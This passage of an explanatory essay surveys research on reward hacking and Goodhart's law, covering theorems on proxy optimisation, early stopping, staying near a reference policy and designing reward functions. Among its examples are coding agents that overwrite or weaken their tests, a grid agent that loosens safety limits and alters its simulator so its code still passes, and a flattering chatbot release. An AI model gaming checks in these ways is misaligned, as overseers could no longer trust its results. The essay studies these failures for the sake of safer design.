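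| | Engagement (the proxy) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 |

Early gains in engagement reduce well-being only slightly, so true utility rises. The last step raises the proxy by only 1% but lowers true utility by more than a tenth.

Their main theorem gives the exact condition under which fully optimising the proxy will push utility to or below any chosen level, however low, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The condition, called compactness, is that for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains in some attributes cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

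Neth's philosophical critique, *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that missing attributes may not be able to fall that far. If the service starts with 3 of each attribute, maximising engagement raises its utility from 6 to 7.07. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach the best outcome. Under *Actual Balance*, at least one missing attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing.

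Both conditions hold if the service starts at 1 and 7, because its utility without well-being is at most 7.07, which is less than 8. Only Minimal Balance holds if it starts at 3 and 3. Actual Balance is the more practical test, since a designer can ask whether any gain in engagement would justify losing all well-being.

Twitter's engagement ranking fits this model fairly well, because posts compete for limited space in a feed and the ranking did not take hostility into account. Overall, users still slightly preferred the posts it selected, so Twitter may not have optimised far enough to make most readers worse off.

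One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can reach the best outcome if the proxy always includes the attributes to which utility is most and least sensitive, and the agent holds the others constant. As Neth points out, the designer would then have to measure the hard-to-measure attributes that made a proxy necessary. A less demanding rule is to stop when things seem to be getting worse and then build a better proxy. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The rule fails if the harm appears late or nobody can tell what caused it.

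### When two reward functions can never conflict

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value *J* is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

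J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the available policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. A set of policies is open if, around each of its policies, it contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The theorem is that if the available policies contain an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions conflict unless they are equivalent. This still holds if we consider only policies that score almost the maximum on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness, because both groups contain open sets.

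Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The robot can clean or leave each room, which gives it eight possible policies. The proxy and the owner's values never rank any two of these policies in opposite orders, because cleaning one more counted room is always worth at least as much to the owner as cleaning the kitchen. A proxy that counted only the attic would rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner prefers the reverse.

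The proxy was safe when the robot had only eight policies to choose from, but it is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 5% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.05 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

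For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that never conflicts with it and is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that rarely matters in practice. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot can only choose between cleaning the kitchen never, half the time or always. Any non-trivial reward function must favour either more cleaning or less, so two such functions either agree completely or conflict.

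A company that compares a dozen versions of its website is choosing from a finite set. Training a chatbot is closer to the open case, because it changes the chatbot's probabilities by tiny amounts. But the finite theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so the company may still be using an unsafe one. Bing's accidental test compared just two versions, and the worse one still scored higher on queries per user.

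### Stopping before the goal declines

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy often raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. The paper treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90°. When the path meets a side of the region, it must turn to follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

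Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If a training step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the worst possibility is that it is at φ + θ to the true one. The step could then do harm if φ + θ exceeds 90°. If the proxy is scaled so that a step straight in its direction gains 1 per unit of distance, training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ

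For θ = 30°, the threshold is 0.5.

| Angle between the step and the proxy's direction | Proxy gain | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The rule allows the first two steps but not the third. This avoids a possible loss of 0.17 but may give up a gain of 0.77.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids that an agent had to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The rule is therefore best suited to settings where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

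The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. A developer could estimate it by paying experts to judge a sample of behaviour, but if the estimate is too low, the agent may go past the safe point. In the 2022 reward-model experiments, quality rose and then fell in a similar way, and the researchers could find the peak because they treated a second model's scores as the true measure of quality.

### Staying near a reference policy

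Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise an agent for moving away from a reference policy, whose behaviour is already known. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025), which Neth cites, studies proxies that correlate with the goal under the reference policy. For a chatbot, the reference policy might be the model before reward training.

A short calculation shows why staying close helps. Put the proxy and the goal on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let their correlation be *r*, which must be positive. The proxy then equals *r* times the goal plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated error. When the policy changes, the error can rise by at most *D*, the square root of a quantity called the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the frequencies of different behaviours have changed. So

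gain on the goal ≥ (gain on the proxy − D√(1 − r²)) / r

If r = 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1, the goal must improve by at least 0.5 when D = 1, but it may get worse by as much as 0.25 when D = 2.

*D* grows fastest when the agent adopts behaviour that used to be very rare. Increasing a behaviour from 1% of answers to 10% makes *D* about 0.9, but increasing it from 0.01% to 10% makes *D* about 10. For the same reason, a streaming service can learn little about sensational titles from past tests of the order in which it lists films.

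Rare behaviour is especially dangerous when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (rare but enormous), as in the model from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Suppose a scorer ranks chatbot answers perfectly by quality, except that one answer in 10,000 exploits a bug and gets the top score despite being only average. The quality of the other answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

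| Answers to choose from | Average quality of the top-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 |

The scorer is right about 99.99% of answers, but a thorough search still finds the exception. A realistic example is a coding agent that overwrites its tests. If the scorer's errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, average quality would keep rising as the search became more thorough.

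The choice of distance matters too. The usual measure of how far a chatbot has moved from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a chatbot that always gave an answer of the faulty kind, this divergence would be only log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, while *D* would be about 100. A penalty on the divergence may therefore be too weak to prevent this failure.

### Rewarding a step on the way

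A proxy can also go wrong by including something the designer values only as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an example with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". They separately imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the two examples can be combined.

Each day the therapist is in one of three states: waiting for a patient (reward 0), giving a patient a practice exercise (−1, because it is unpleasant), or completing a cure (100). Each day it waits, there is a 1% chance that a patient arrives. After an exercise, it can move on to the cure or repeat the exercise. After a cure, it goes back to waiting.

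The designer wants to encourage exercises, so the proxy pays 5 for each of them instead of −1.

| Average reward per day | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cure each patient and wait for the next | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Repeat the exercise for ever | −1.00 | 5.00 |

A therapist trained on the proxy never cures anyone and earns the lowest possible true reward. Even a reward of 1 per exercise, a hundredth of the reward for a cure, would be enough to cause this.

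The mistake does so much harm because, in this environment, the agent can seldom return to the high-reward state but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is useful only because of where it leads. If a new patient arrived every day, curing patients would earn an average of 35 a day on the proxy, and the therapist would finish each treatment.

Human ratings can produce the same mistake without anyone intending it. A reviewer who compares two short clips may prefer the one with the exercise because it leads towards a cure. The usual method of fitting a reward model assumes that the reviewer liked the exercise itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps and reviewers who judge perfectly where each step leads, the model learns a state's future value instead of its immediate reward. In the therapist's case, the agent would repeat the exercise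 forever if a cure was worth more than about 1.01.

They also describe a trained agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge that waited at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key beyond it. The racing boat that kept circling a harbour for points failed in a similar way, but its points came from the game itself rather than from ratings.

Marklund and colleagues cite a safer way to encourage progress, a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that adds bonuses without changing how policies rank. In a simple version, the therapist gets 5 for starting an exercise and loses 5 when it moves on. Repeating the exercise brings no further bonus, so the true reward of −1 a day makes repetition the worst choice again.

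### Replacing an outcome with its causes

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, offer a procedure for choosing what to reward. It has three steps.

1. List the task's objectives and keep asking why each one matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", for example. Then find a measurable outcome for each, such as the cost of a trip in dollars.
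2. Draw a graph of which outcomes cause which, and choose the cheapest set of measurements that covers them all.
3. Ask a person to choose between pairs of hypothetical results, and keep only the weights that agree with every answer. Each question is designed to cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half.

The first step should remove most rewards for things that matter only as means, because the designer would ask why an exercise matters and arrive at the cure. But the second step can bring them back. It counts an outcome as covered if the designer measures it directly, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. The designer can therefore measure an early variable instead of a later one that is harder to measure.

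This is safe for a trip whose cost is tolls plus fuel at a fixed price, because the right weights on tolls and litres of fuel reproduce that cost exactly. The agent then cannot improve its score without making the trip cheaper.

In the therapist's case, however, the rule lets the designer count exercises and ignore cures if the graph shows exercises as the only cause of a cure. Adding "moves on to the next stage" as a second cause does not fix this, because Shi and Knox's reward is a weighted sum. The sum would still give credit for exercises when the therapist never moved on, although a cure requires both.

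The replacement is therefore safe only if the graph includes every cause that the agent can influence, the reward combines those causes as they combine in the world, and that relationship stays the same once the agent starts to optimise. Shi and Knox assume that the designer knows the graph, and they report no experiments. Where a later outcome is affordable to measure, even on a sample, checking it would reveal a bad replacement.

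### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

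They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold *V*, which is no higher than what the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the goal would achieve. An agent that acts without such knowledge is usually useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

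bits needed ≥ (1/p) × K(V, q)

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number *q* is small when optimising an arbitrary objective almost always gives results worth close to nothing. *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities *V* and *q*.

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, *K* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte, which is a lot of human judgement but not impossible to provide. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

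The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Real reward models generalise between similar cases. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of outcomes but none between groups, which is still a severe restriction.

In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Some coding agents already do something similar on a small scale by weakening their tests.

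Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a little information about the goal is enough for some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, to do better than acting without information. The theorem does not show how to find that degree. The results also do not apply directly to a model that developers train for a limited time and then release without further training, because such a model need not be maximising any objective when people use it.

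### Worst cases and typical systems

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition counts any conflict between two reward functions, even one that involves behaviour training would never produce. When the cleaning robot acts at random, its proxy is hackable, but full training on that proxy would still make it clean both the attic and the bedroom, giving the owner at least 2 of a possible 3.

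Experiments give some idea of how often optimising a proxy does harm. Karwowski and colleagues found a rate of 19.3%, and Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Both rates depend on the environments and proxies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate for commercial chatbots.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes the size of a conflict into account for an agent that has the right reward function but plans with an imperfect simulation of the world. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulation's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the agent effectively plans 10 steps ahead, one policy cannot beat another by more than about 0.09 in the simulation and also lose to it by more than about 0.09 in reality, out of a possible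 total of 10. At 100 steps, the limit is about 9 out of 100. A simulation that is good enough for short plans may therefore be unreliable for long ones.
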